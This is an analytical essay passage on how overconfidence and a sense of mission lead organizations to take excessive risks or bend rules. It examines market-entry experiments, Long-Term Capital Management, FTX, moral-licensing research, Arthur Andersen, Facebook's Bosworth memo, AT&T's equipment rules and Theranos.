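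50 − 10(*n* − *c*) dollars.

Five entrants too many therefore brought the total to zero, and a sixth made it negative.

Chance decided the ranking in half of the rounds, and skill at puzzles or at a quiz about sports and current events decided it in the other half. Players did not learn their ranks until the end, so they could not adjust to bad news. The entrants' combined profit averaged $16.87 when chance decided the ranking and minus $1.56 when skill did. Under the profit formula, this difference means that almost two more people entered per round when skill decided the ranking.

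In some sessions, the experimenters told people in advance that payoffs would depend on skill. Average profit in those sessions fell from $13.96 in the chance rounds to minus $13.13 in the skill rounds, a drop equivalent to nearly three extra entrants. Without that announcement, it fell only from $19.79 to $10.83. People who volunteered because they were good at quizzes apparently forgot that the others in the room had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference-group neglect. They also paid players for correctly forecasting how many would enter. Players entered even though their forecasts implied poor profits for the average entrant, so underestimating the number of competitors does not fully explain their decisions.

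A company that hires only outstanding graduates could make this mistake. Its staff may be right that they are better than most people in their field, but the company has to beat rivals that recruited from the same classes, and it may have no advantage over them.

Camerer and Lovallo's result is less secure than the account above suggests. In six of their eight sessions, all the players were men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment in New Zealand with 118 people, half of them women. The combined profit averaged $29.27 when chance decided and $26.15 when skill did, a difference that could easily be random. The difference was no larger among people who had signed up knowing that skill would count. In those sessions women entered less often than men, but they had also done worse on the quiz, so staying out was sensible.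 When Danková and Servátka left out two sessions whose rounds did not match, they found weak evidence of the original effect. They found none in a second experiment that used sums instead of the quiz.

Task difficulty also seems to matter. In market-entry experiments by Don Moore and others, too many people entered when the task was easy, and hard tasks put people off. People who find a task difficult often assume that others find it easier. A firm attempting something extremely hard might therefore overestimate its chance of success without thinking itself better than its competitors. Reference-group neglect is a plausible danger for a company of proud specialists, but the experiments do not show that it is a general danger.

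### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), the hedge fund that Stein and others have called narcissistic, shows the danger of overconfidence when people bet with borrowed money. The bond trader John Meriwether founded it in 1994. Two of his partners, Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1997. The fund looked for pairs of similar securities whose prices had drifted apart and bet that the gap would close. Each trade earned very little, so the partners borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile.

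Leverage, in its simplest sense, is the ratio of a fund's assets to its own capital. A fund with $1 of its own and $24 of borrowed money has $25 of assets and a leverage of 25 to 1. If the assets lose 4% of their value, the fund loses all its capital. At 50 to 1, a 2% fall is enough to do this. A fund at 2 to 1 could lose almost half its assets and still pay its debts.

Duchon and Burns write that LTCM's leverage reached 50 to 1 in 1998, whereas *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress, gives 28 to 1. The figures differ largely because they use capital from different months. At the end of August 1998 the fund had about $125 billion of assets. According to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*, it had started the year with about $4.8 billion in equity, and dividing the August assets by that figure gives a ratio of about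 26 to 1. By the end of August only about $2.3 billion of equity was left, which makes the ratio about 54 to 1.

Leverage rises when a fund loses money, even if it borrows nothing more. If a fund's assets are 28 times its capital, a 2% fall in the assets wipes out 56% of the capital and raises the ratio to about 62 to 1. Another 2% fall would wipe out the rest.

The partners had also increased the fund's leverage on purpose. At the end of 1997 they returned about $2.7 billion to outside investors and kept their trading positions roughly the same size. That step alone would raise a fund's leverage from about 18 to 1 to 28 to 1. They left most of their own wealth in the fund, much as Malmendier and Tate's overconfident executives held on to their options. This is hard to explain unless the partners sincerely believed in what they were doing.

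In August 1998 Russia stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world sold risky securities and bought safe ones, and the price gaps that LTCM expected to close became wider. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month. Its partners had expected typical daily swings of about $45 million. If one day's result does not affect the next, the typical swing over a month of 21 trading days is √21 times as large, or about $206 million. The August loss was nearly nine times that. Under the bell-shaped distribution that simple risk calculations assume, a month that bad would not be expected even once in the age of the universe. It is much more likely that the estimate was wrong, as it was when NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. Picone and colleagues call this kind of mistake overprecision. The partners may have been right that most of the price gaps would eventually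 close, but the fund had borrowed too much to wait.

By September the fund had lost almost 90% of its capital. The Federal Reserve feared that a rushed sale of the fund's holdings would disrupt already troubled markets, so it brought together the main lenders, who put in about $3.6 billion and took control.

Duchon and Burns attribute the crisis to the partners' narcissism. The partners' leverage ratio of 28 to 1 does not establish this. GAO put Goldman Sachs at 34 to 1 in the same year, Merrill Lynch at 30, Lehman Brothers at 28 and Morgan Stanley at 22. Those firms held less volatile assets, according to the securities regulator, and had more varied sources of income, but a ratio so common on Wall Street is not in itself a sign of arrogance.

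LTCM's leverage looks more unusual beside that of other hedge funds. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) reports that most hedge funds that filed accounts with the futures regulator had leverage below 2 to 1, but at least ten funds with more than $100 million in capital exceeded 10 to 1, and the most indebted of them exceeded 30 to 1. Better evidence of overconfidence than LTCM's leverage is that the partners took large positions in markets where, according to Duchon and Burns, they had no experience, and that they reduced their safety margin after several very good years.

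LTCM could not have borrowed so much unless its lenders had thought highly of the partners too. Some let the fund trade without the deposit they normally required to protect against losses. Regulators told GAO that lenders had relied too heavily on the partners' reputations. The regulators also blamed competition for hedge funds' business and the loose credit standards common in good times.

### A purpose that seems to justify the gamble

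LTCM's partners were trying to get rich, and for that purpose a second billion dollars is worth much less than the first. People who intend to give their money away can argue that this does not apply to them.

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, and he said that he meant to give nearly all his wealth to good causes. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. He argued that donors should be close to risk neutral, which means choosing the bet with the highest expected value (the average of the possible results, weighted by probability) regardless of how widely the results vary. This follows if every dollar does the same amount of good. Someone who spends a fortune on himself soon runs out of things he needs, but a donor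 can buy mosquito nets against malaria for a long time before an extra net protects fewer people than the first did.

In December 2020 Bankman-Fried described on Twitter a hypothetical bet in which he had $100,000 and a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times whatever he staked. Under a standard rule for gamblers, he would stake about $10,000. He said he would stake more like $50,000, because an extra dollar lost little of its value to him as he grew richer. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the only one. Bankman-Fried added some caveats but was willing to play repeatedly. When Cowen objected that this would almost surely end in nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that it might also end in something enormously valuable.

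Suppose a donor stakes everything on a 51% chance to double it, ten times in a row. Each round multiplies expected wealth by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02, so after ten rounds it is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22, times the starting amount. But a single loss leaves the donor with nothing. The chance of winning all ten rounds, and ending with 1,024 times the starting amount, is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12% (1 in 840).

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the gamblers' rule that Bankman-Fried rejected. Published in 1956, it gives the stake that makes a fortune grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet with a probability *p* of winning, the stake is a fraction 2*p* − 1 of the bettor's current wealth, or 2% when *p* is 51%.

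| After ten rounds at a 51% chance | Stake everything each time | Stake 2% each time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wealth, as a multiple of the start | 1.22 | 1.004 |
| Chance of having nothing | 99.88% | 0 |
| Worst result | 0 | 0.82 |
| Best result | 1,024 | 1.22 |

Ten rounds are too few for the smaller stake to earn much. After 10,000 rounds, the median fortune of someone who follows Kelly's rule would be about 7.4 times the original, while the donor who always stakes everything would almost certainly have nothing left.

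A rational person need not follow Kelly's rule. It suits people who value every doubling of their wealth equally, and the economist Paul Samuelson argued for years that nobody is obliged to feel that way. A risk-neutral donor makes no arithmetical mistake by staking everything, since 1.22 is more than 1.004. But the argument applies in practice only if money for real causes behaves as it assumes.

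Bankman-Fried argued that the world's problems could absorb trillions of dollars, so the next dollar would do almost as much good even after he had given away his fortune. That is plausible for global poverty. But his foundation also gave heavily to small fields, such as pandemic prevention and AI safety, and quickly became one of their largest donors. A thousand times as much money would not have done a thousand times as much good in those fields, because they had too few people and projects to fund. When the foundation closed, other donors could not easily fill the gap.

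The argument also depends on knowing the odds. If the true chance of winning each round is 49% instead of 51%, expected wealth after ten rounds is 0.82 times the starting amount instead of 1.22 times. Small errors also hurt a bettor who follows Kelly's rule. If she believes the chance is 52% when it is really 51%, she will stake 4% instead of 2%, and her long-run growth will fall to about zero. If she believes it is 54%, she will stake 8% and gradually lose her money. Anyone who is both indifferent to risk and too optimistic about the odds will keep accepting large bets that are bad even by their own standard. The surveyed entrepreneurs' views of their own prospects suggest that people can misjudge the odds by more than a few percentage points.

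### Who bears the loss

The donor in the double-or-nothing example can lose no more than the original fortune, but Bankman-Fried's companies lost other people's money. Customers had deposited money at FTX to trade, and Alameda used it to repay its lenders, make investments, and pay for donations and political contributions. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy within days. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors in FTX and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders.

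Using other people's money changes the calculation even when the odds are good. Suppose someone secretly takes $100 from a customer and bets it at even money with a 51% chance of winning. If he wins, he returns the $100 and has $100 for charity. If he loses, the customer's money is gone. On average, charity gains $51 and the customer loses $49. A risk-neutral observer who adds up everyone's money sees a gain of $2, but it comes with a large transfer from the customer, who did not agree to it. The bettor also has a reason to accept far worse odds, because he counts the winnings and someone else pays for the losses. People who might be harmed by a disaster at a frontier AI lab would be in the customer's position.

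Founders who think very highly of themselves may be especially good at raising money from others. In *Hubristic Start-up Founders*, Sundermeier, Gersch and Freiling (2020) concluded from expert interviews and two case studies that such founders are likely to fail overall but excel at presenting a vision and winning commitments from outsiders. Two cases cannot establish how common this is, but the pattern fits Bankman-Fried, who had backing from well-known investment firms, and LTCM's partners, whose lenders trusted their reputations.

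FTX's customers later recovered more than expected. Under the plan that a court approved in October 2024, most were to receive about 119% of what their accounts had been worth on the day of the bankruptcy. But cryptocurrency prices had risen so much since then that a customer who had owned one bitcoin could buy back only about a third of one. Part of the recovery came from FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic, which the bankruptcy administrators sold for about $1.3 billion. That gain was lucky, and it does not make the original decision better, because the customers had never agreed to finance a young AI company.

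It is harder to tell how much Bankman-Fried's philosophy had to do with it. He made his remarks about risk before the collapse, not in hindsight. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified at his trial in 2023 that he had talked about accepting a coin flip that might destroy the world, provided that the world would be more than twice as good if he won. But people can say bold things about hypothetical bets and still act for ordinary reasons. Ellison also testified that Alameda took billions from FTX's customers in mid-2022 to repay lenders who wanted their money back after cryptocurrency prices crashed. Many failing traders have gambled with clients' money to avoid ruin without any theory of charity. Days after the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried agreed in messages to the journalist Kelsey Piper that his talk about ethics had been mostly a front. At his trial he denied intending to defraud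 anyone.

His views are good evidence that an intelligent person can reason from a generous purpose to accepting almost unlimited risk, but we can't infer much from them about a whole organization. Only a few close colleagues admitted to knowing about the missing money. Most of FTX's staff learned of it in November 2022, when some of them lost their own savings on the exchange.

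## Whether a good purpose loosens the rules

Most people who work for a good cause face smaller decisions about rules than Bankman-Fried did when he gambled billions of dollars at FTX. Suppose an engineer at a company that makes cheap heart monitors for poor countries has to choose, late on a Friday, between running the last safety test and signing the form without it. The company's purpose might make her more or less careful, and psychologists have reasons to expect either.

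Moral licensing is the proposed effect by which doing good makes people more willing to do wrong later. If the effect is real, the engineer may skip the test because she feels she has already done her share. *Does Working for a Socially Responsible Organization Make Employees More or Less Prosocial?*, a manuscript by management researchers, describes two versions of the theory. In one, people keep a rough moral tally, and good deeds earn credit that can offset later bad ones. In the other, good deeds act as credentials that change how a later act looks, so that signing an unchecked form seems like an understandable shortcut by a decent person. People may also gain credentials from the good deeds of a group they belong to, so an employer's mission could affect staff who have done nothing especially good themselves.

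The engineer might also sign because she wants to help. If the monitors ship on Monday, the company meets its deadline and patients get them sooner. The management scholar Elizabeth Umphress and her colleagues use the term unethical pro-organizational behavior for acts that members intend to benefit their organization but that break laws or widely shared standards of conduct. For a 2010 paper, they asked employees how willing they would be to do things like exaggerate the quality of their company's products to customers. Employees who identified strongly with their employer were more willing only if they also believed strongly in returning favors. Some would probably behave better or worse in practice than they said they would.

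The moral consistency hypothesis predicts the opposite of licensing. People dislike acting against their self-image, which they form partly by noticing what they do. An engineer who spends her days making monitors for the poor may come to see herself as someone who looks after patients, and so run the test.

Consistency doesn't necessarily protect against unethical acts on the organization's behalf, though, because someone who sees herself as a servant of the mission is acting in character when she bends a rule for its sake. Such acts usually harm customers or the public, whereas an employee who feels licensed may well cheat her employer.

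### Experiments with online workers

List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 3,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers had to type out ten scanned passages of German. They could skip a passage at full pay by reporting it as unreadable, although only about one in ten passages was. They received a tenth of their wage in advance and could leave with it. Some learned that the employer was giving the equivalent of 5% of its wage bill to UNICEF's education programs.

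The economists expected this news to have two opposing effects. In a simplified version of their model, a worker goes on cheating until the benefit of a little more cheating, *b*, equals the extra guilt, *g*, plus the pull of gratitude toward the employer, *a*:

*b* = *g* + *a*.

The donation should make workers more grateful, because the employer seems kinder. It should also make them feel less guilty about cheating if they take some of the credit for the gift. Cheating increases only if guilt falls by more than gratitude rises.

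Cheating was more common among workers who read about a donation after accepting the job. In that group, 25.9% cheated in one way or the other, compared with 20.9% of workers who heard nothing about a donation, a relative increase of 24%. The extra cheaters seem to have cheated less, since cheaters in the donation group skipped or failed to deliver an average of 6.6 passages, compared with 7.4 in the other group.

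The wording mattered, however. Among workers who read that the firm was donating "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project", 27.1% cheated. When the message credited the firm alone, 24.7% cheated, which was not clearly different from the baseline of 20.9%. A further group read the firm's message before deciding whether to take the job, and 22.6% of them cheated. This group most resembles people who join a mission-driven firm, because they also know about the mission when they apply. Across all three groups that heard about the donation, 24.8% cheated, and chance alone would produce a difference that large from the baseline about 8% of the time.

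Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, objected that few companies say they do good works on their workers' behalf. They hired 697 people on the same website to make five market research calls for an eyewear company. Some read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a needy child for every pair it sold, and others read that customers got a second pair free. The researchers secretly owned the phone numbers, so they knew who had called. Workers who read about the donations reported about 26% fewer calls that they had not made, but they were just as likely to invent survey answers to earn a bonus.

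For their second, larger experiment in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2022) hired 3,907 people to copy information into five websites, which the researchers again controlled. Some workers read that the employer gave 5% of its profits to help the community and the environment, and others that it tried to be honest, ethical and fair. After adjusting for differences between workers, the researchers estimated that each message reduced shirking by about three percentage points. Telling workers that the employer might check their work also reduced misconduct, but the messages about values added little once workers knew this.

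| Experiment | What workers read | Cheated without the message | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Momeni | The firm donates on the workers' behalf | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| List and Momeni | The firm donates | 20.9% | 24.7% |
| List and Momeni | The firm donates (read before taking the job) | 20.9% | 22.6% |
| Burbano and Chiles | The firm donates part of its profits | 22.0% | 18.8% |
| Burbano and Chiles | The firm values honesty and fairness | 22.0% | 20.4% |

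These effects are small, and their direction seems to depend on who gets the credit. Licensing appears most clearly when the employer tells workers that the good deed is partly theirs. Frontier AI labs and other mission-driven firms often tell their staff something similar, so the result deserves more attention than its size suggests. But the workers in these experiments worked for less than half an hour for an employer they would never meet, and they cheated only for their own benefit and at the employer's expense. Neither research team tested whether a good purpose makes people more willing to deceive outsiders for the employer's sake, which is the greater danger in an organization with devoted members.

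Burbano and Chiles found a hint of licensing in individuals. In the 2022 experiment, people who said they often volunteered and gave to charity were three percentage points more likely to shirk and four points more likely to claim a false bonus. About half the workers answered the same questions four months later for what looked like a different employer, and the pattern held. The researchers think these people felt licensed by their own good deeds. But people who exaggerate their charity work may also lie about phone calls, and they could have exaggerated in both surveys.

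### Whether the meaning of the work decides the direction

Whether employees believe their employer is sincere seems to affect how they respond to its good works. Before their first experiment with real workers, Burbano and Chiles asked about 200 full-time employees to imagine working for the eyewear company. Those who thought the company was doing good said they would be less likely to lie to it if it gave glasses away, while the rest said they would be more likely to.

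The management scholar Madeline Ong and her colleagues looked instead at what people think of their own jobs. In their manuscript on socially responsible employers, an early version of the project, they predicted that when an employer did good, people with meaningful work would become more generous and people without it less generous. In one experiment, 240 workers on Mechanical Turk read about either Amazon's good works or its commercial success. They also read either a researcher's account of how much their work had helped science or another worker's account of earning useful extra income. They then said how much of a $50 prize they would give to a housing charity if they won it. Among those who had read the researcher's account, reading about Amazon's good works raised the average gift from $11.26 to $16.29. Among the others, it lowered the average from $13.83 to $11.40, but that difference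 could easily be chance.

The published version of the research no longer predicted licensing. In *When corporate social responsibility motivates employee citizenship behavior*, Ong, Mayer and colleagues (2018) surveyed employees and, in two of their three studies, the employees' supervisors too. In the first two studies, people whose jobs had a large effect on others helped their colleagues more if they worked for a socially responsible company. People whose jobs had little effect on others helped about as much whether or not their company was socially responsible. So there is fair evidence that a socially responsible employer makes people with meaningful jobs more helpful, and little evidence that it makes anyone else less helpful.

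This is mostly good news for organizations with ambitious missions, because their staff tend to find the work meaningful. But Ong and colleagues measured helpfulness toward coworkers, which is different from obeying rules. An employee who stays late to help a coworker finish a report might also help him hide a fault in it.

### Companies and executives with a good name

Studies of whole firms cover conduct that hurts outsiders, but cause is harder to separate from coincidence in them. In *License to Ill* (2013), Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong followed 49 large American companies whose chief executives had received a fair amount of press coverage. Companies that had behaved more responsibly in the past later did more things that harmed employees, customers or communities. Nealon, who described the study for the University of California, gives the rate as roughly one bad act for every five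 good ones. The pattern was stronger where the chief executive tried to appear moral.

Nealon's example is the oil company BP. In 2008 its chief executive, Tony Hayward, declared its safety record among the best in the industry, and two years later the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people. The example is an imperfect fit for licensing because Hayward's safety campaign was partly a response to an old problem that BP had not solved. An explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 people in 2005, two years before he took over. Other companies may also do good because they have caused harm or expect to. A large firm also has more opportunities for both good and bad acts, and reporters watch it more closely. These explanations are hard to rule out with a sample of 49 firms chosen for their press coverage.

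Bouwman and Indriawan (2025), in *Moral Licensing at the Top*, used a larger sample and a clearer event. They studied 239 chief executives of American companies who won a prestigious award between 2005 and 2022, mostly from Ernst & Young, *Forbes* or *Fortune*. After the award, the cost of the damage done by their companies' air pollution rose by about 14% relative to that of companies whose chief executives had not won one. The effect was larger where shares made up more of the executive's pay, and it seemed weaker among women, though women ran only 4% of the companies in the data.

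A second statistical method put the increase at 53%. The wide gap between the two estimates suggests that neither is precise. Growth may also explain some of the increase, because the main analysis adjusts for a company's revenue in one year but measures its pollution in the next. A company that expanded after its chief executive's triumph would therefore seem to have become dirtier. The data provider also estimates some of the pollution from industry averages instead of measuring it.

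It is even more doubtful whether this is moral licensing. None of the awards were for environmental or other moral achievements. Bouwman and Indriawan argue that professional success can give a leader a kind of moral credit, but they did not measure how moral the winners felt. Hubris would explain the result at least as well, since chief executives whom the press admired also paid more for acquisitions. The study is therefore better evidence for the effect of praise on leaders' behavior than for the effect of good deeds.

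### How much of the licensing effect survives

Laboratory experiments made the theory popular. In 2001 Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported that people who had first had the chance to reject sexist statements were later more willing to favor a man for a job. Similarly, people who had first shown that they were not racially prejudiced were more willing to favor a white candidate. In 2015 Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg combined 91 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.31, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. With an effect of this size, the average person in the licensed group behaves worse than about 62% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

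The studies had about 81 participants on average. If researchers split 81 people evenly into two groups, they will detect an effect of 0.31 only a little over a quarter of the time. A small study needs a large effect, or luck, to get a clear result, and journals have tended to prefer clear results. The average effect in published studies can therefore be too high even if researchers conducted every study honestly.

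Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for publication bias in two ways. One method uses the tendency of small studies to report bigger effects to estimate what a very large study would find. It gave an effect of −0.05, or no licensing. The other method estimates how much more likely significant results were to be published, and it gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high, which leaves a small effect or none. A later replication of Monin and Miller's work, with methods registered before data collection, did not find the effect.

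Whether participants are observed may explain why the results conflict. The most recent analysis, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025), combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correction for publication bias, the effect was *g* = 0.51 when participants were observed and −0.01 when they weren't (*g* is nearly the same measure as *d*). In the observed experiments, the data were about nine times as likely if licensing exists as if it doesn't, with about the same ratio reversed in the unobserved ones. Many of the failed replications took place online, where people are usually alone.

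If this is right, licensing has more to do with reputation than with conscience. People who have just been seen doing good can expect others to interpret their next act generously, but a good deed nobody saw does nothing for their reputation. Rotella and colleagues did not settle whether people also license themselves privately, though the corrected average gives little reason to expect it.

Outsiders are almost always watching a firm with a public moral image. Its managers might therefore take liberties that outsiders can see and excuse, such as making a vague safety claim, filing a report late or breaking a voluntary promise, because they expect regulators and journalists to assume that they meant well. There is less reason to fear that staff who are privately proud of the mission will falsify records that nobody else reads. A moral image could also make managers more careful, since a firm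 that preaches safety has more to lose when a reporter catches it being careless.

This still goes well beyond the evidence. The observed and unobserved experiments probably differed in other ways, and the participants were individuals acting for themselves. A better test would compare companies whose good deeds attracted publicity with companies whose similar deeds did not. A 2024 study by Chu and colleagues, described by Bouwman and Indriawan, comes close to this test. It found that Chinese firms that developed green technology often did less for their employees or for charity, particularly when the technology had won public recognition. But the firms may have done less because they had spent the money on the technology.

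### Arthur Andersen

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had one of the best moral reputations in American business. Its staff liked to tell how the founder, soon after opening the firm in 1913, refused to approve a railway company's misleading accounts and said there was not enough money in Chicago to change his mind. By the 1990s the firm was selling ethics advice to other companies. Barbara Ley Toffler, who ran that business, wrote in *Final Accounting* (2003) that colleagues looked at her as though she came from another world when she asked about ethics inside the firm. They believed Andersen was ethical, so they saw little need to check.

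Toffler wrote after the firm had collapsed, and hindsight may have affected her memory, but some of the evidence predates the collapse. In June 2001 the US securities regulator fined Andersen $7 million over its audits of the garbage company Waste Management, and found that it had knowingly or recklessly approved false accounts. That February, senior partners had discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an internal email, they knew Enron's accounting was aggressive but decided Andersen had the right people and processes to manage the risk. A month later, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an in-house accounting expert who had objected to some of its methods, Andersen removed him from work on Enron.

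The partners trusted their safeguards and then weakened one of them. Money is an obvious alternative explanation. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and according to the same email, the fees might reach $100 million a year. Those fees would also have tempted partners at a firm with no moral reputation. But Andersen's reputation may have made it easier to give in, because people who are sure of their integrity have less reason to ask whether a fee is affecting their judgment. Clients and investors made a similar mistake when they treated Andersen's name on a set of accounts as a guarantee.

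In October and November 2001, as regulators began to investigate Enron, Andersen employees destroyed many documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it soon stopped auditing public companies. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge had let the jury convict without finding that anyone knew the shredding was wrong. The shredding was unethical pro-organizational behavior if the employees meant to protect the firm and knew they should not, but not if they thought they were following an ordinary policy on old files, and the courts never settled which was the case.

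### A memo about growth at Facebook

Andersen's partners did not argue that their firm's good character entitled it to break rules, but a Facebook executive came much closer to doing so in writing. In June 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a vice president who had worked on many of the company's main products, posted a memo called "The Ugly" for his colleagues. He wrote that connecting people was valuable enough to justify all the company's work on growth, including what he called questionable practices for importing users' contacts. He acknowledged that someone might die because bullies had found them on Facebook, or in a terrorist attack planned there, but he held that anything that connected more people more often was "de facto good".

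Bosworth's memo makes a different argument from moral licensing, in which earlier good deeds excuse a later bad one. It treats the questionable act as itself good because it serves the mission. The argument goes directly from importance to exemption, two of the four claims that make up exceptionalism. It also has no clear limit, since the memo names no harm that would be too great.

BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018, when Facebook was already in trouble because the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused its users' data. Bosworth replied that he did not agree with the memo and had not when he wrote it. He said he had wanted to provoke a discussion, and that the memo was one of the most unpopular things he had ever posted inside the company. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with it and that "we've never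 believed the ends justify the means."

Both men had good reason to say this once the memo was public, so their denials prove little, though it would be unfair to ignore them. Executives sometimes write provocative things to start an argument, and a memo that annoyed most of its readers is poor evidence of what those readers believed. The contact importing is more informative than the talk of terrorism because Facebook was actually doing it and Bosworth expected colleagues to recognize it as questionable. But the practice also brought in users and therefore advertising revenue, so a company with no mission might have done the same.

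## Partners, customers and outside experts

Staff can often bend a rule for the sake of the mission without asking anyone outside the organization. But the organization still needs ideas, money and customers from outside, and outsiders usually want something in return. An investor may want a say in strategy, and a customer may want proof that the product works. People who believe that only they can do the work properly already have a reason to refuse these requests.

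### Ideas from elsewhere

Engineers use the phrase "not invented here" when a group rejects an idea because it came from someone else. According to the folklore described by Katz and Allen (1980) in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, engineers who have worked together for several years come to believe that they have a monopoly on knowledge in their field and that their competitors are too far behind to produce anything useful. Such a team makes the same claim about its ability that an exceptionalist firm makes about itself.

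Katz and Allen studied 50 project teams at the research site of a large American corporation. On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, the site's 345 professionals reported whom they had talked to about work. Nine managers used a seven-point scale to rate the projects they knew. The ten teams whose members had averaged less than a year and a half on the project received a mean rating of 4.29. The ten teams whose members had averaged five years or more received 4.07, and the 30 teams in between received about 4.9.

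Katz and Allen fitted a curve to a smoothed version of these ratings. If *t* is the average number of years that members have spent on the team, the predicted rating is

4.89 × *t*⁰·²⁷ × *e*⁻⁰·¹⁰ᵗ.

The middle term grows as colleagues learn to work together, and the last term falls as something wears the team down. The curve peaks at 2.7 years, where 0.27/*t* equals 0.10.

The cause of the decline in ratings is less clear. Among the 30 teams whose members had worked together for an average of at least 2.5 years, those that had been together longer talked less with professionals outside the company (a correlation of −0.32), which fits the folklore. But they also talked less among themselves (−0.39), which Katz and Allen had not expected, and they talked to suppliers and customers about as much as the other teams did. In the 12 development teams, less contact with the company's other divisions,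 such as marketing and manufacturing, explained the decline better than less contact with outside professionals, which did not explain it at all. In the published version, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), Katz and Allen still considered the drop in communication the best explanation.

The study measured the engineers' isolation, but nobody asked them what they thought of outsiders. Arrogance is only one possible cause of that isolation. People who have spent six years on a narrow problem may have fewer questions that an outsider could answer.

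Later researchers studied this attitude more directly. In *In Search for the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome* (2016), Katrin Hussinger and Annelies Wastyn used survey data on German firms and found internal resistance mainly to knowledge from competitors, particularly at successful firms. Hila Lifshitz-Assaf observed scientists and engineers at NASA after the agency posted 14 of its research problems online in 2009 for anyone to solve. A semi-retired radio engineer found a better way to forecast solar storms. In *Dismantling Knowledge Boundaries at NASA* (2018), Lifshitz-Assaf reports that people who thought of themselves as problem solvers tended to avoid using outside solutions, while those who came to see their job as finding solutions from any source used them. Self-image therefore seems to matter, though in this case it involved pride in a profession at least as much as pride in NASA.

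### Equipment that AT&T did not make

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century, and its managers saw this as a public mission. From 1908 its advertisements promised "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". Its terms of service allowed customers to attach only company-supplied equipment to their telephones.

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece to keep other people in the room from overhearing a call. In 1948 its maker complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, that AT&T was threatening customers who used it. AT&T answered that the cup made speech harder to understand and that it controlled attachments to maintain the quality of the network. The FCC sided with AT&T in 1955. A federal appeals court overruled the commission the next year, noting that a caller could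 get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. The judges held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

AT&T relaxed its terms only slightly. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold a cradle called the Carterfone that linked a telephone handset to a two-way radio, so that an office could call a truck or an oil rig. AT&T told customers not to use it. In 1968 the FCC found that the Carterfone did not harm the network and struck down the ban because it covered harmless devices along with harmful ones. Telephone companies could still set technical standards.

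AT&T then required customers to rent a protective unit from the company before they connected another firm's equipment. A National Academy of Sciences panel agreed in 1970 that badly designed equipment could send dangerous voltages down the line or disrupt other people's calls. But the panel thought published standards and a certification program could prevent this as well as AT&T's units could. The FCC adopted such a program in 1975, and customers soon plugged in other firms' telephones, answering machines and modems.

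AT&T was right about the hazard but wrong to think that no one else could deal with it. It also had money at stake, because its subsidiary Western Electric made the telephones that customers rented. An executive who sincerely believed in one system would have raised the same objections to the Carterfone as one who was protecting rental income. AT&T's objection to the Hush-A-Phone is harder to excuse on technical or public-spirited grounds, since the device had no electrical connection to the network and affected only the two people on the call.

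### A comparison that Theranos refused

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and said its machines could run a wide range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. In 2010 the drugstore chain Walgreens agreed to offer the tests in its stores and hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, to assess the technology. According to *Bad Blood* (2018), by John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the company, Hunter asked to see the laboratory and proposed comparing Theranos's results for 50 patients with those of Stanford's hospital. Theranos refused both requests. Hunter kept asking questions, so Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, got Walgreens to exclude him from meetings and calls.

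Walgreens executives went along with Theranos partly because they feared that its machines might work and their competitor CVS would get them. They also had a favorable two-page summary of a meeting with scientists from Johns Hopkins University, who had seen the company's data but had not tested a machine.

Walgreens began offering Theranos's blood tests in one store in September 2013 and eventually offered them in about 40. Theranos ran most of the tests on other manufacturers' machines and used its own for only about a dozen of the more than 200 types it sold. Federal laboratory inspectors, who did not need Theranos's consent to inspect, arrived in the fall of 2015 and found faults that put patients in immediate danger. Theranos then withdrew two years of results from its own machines. Walgreens, which had put in $140 million, ended the partnership in June 2016.

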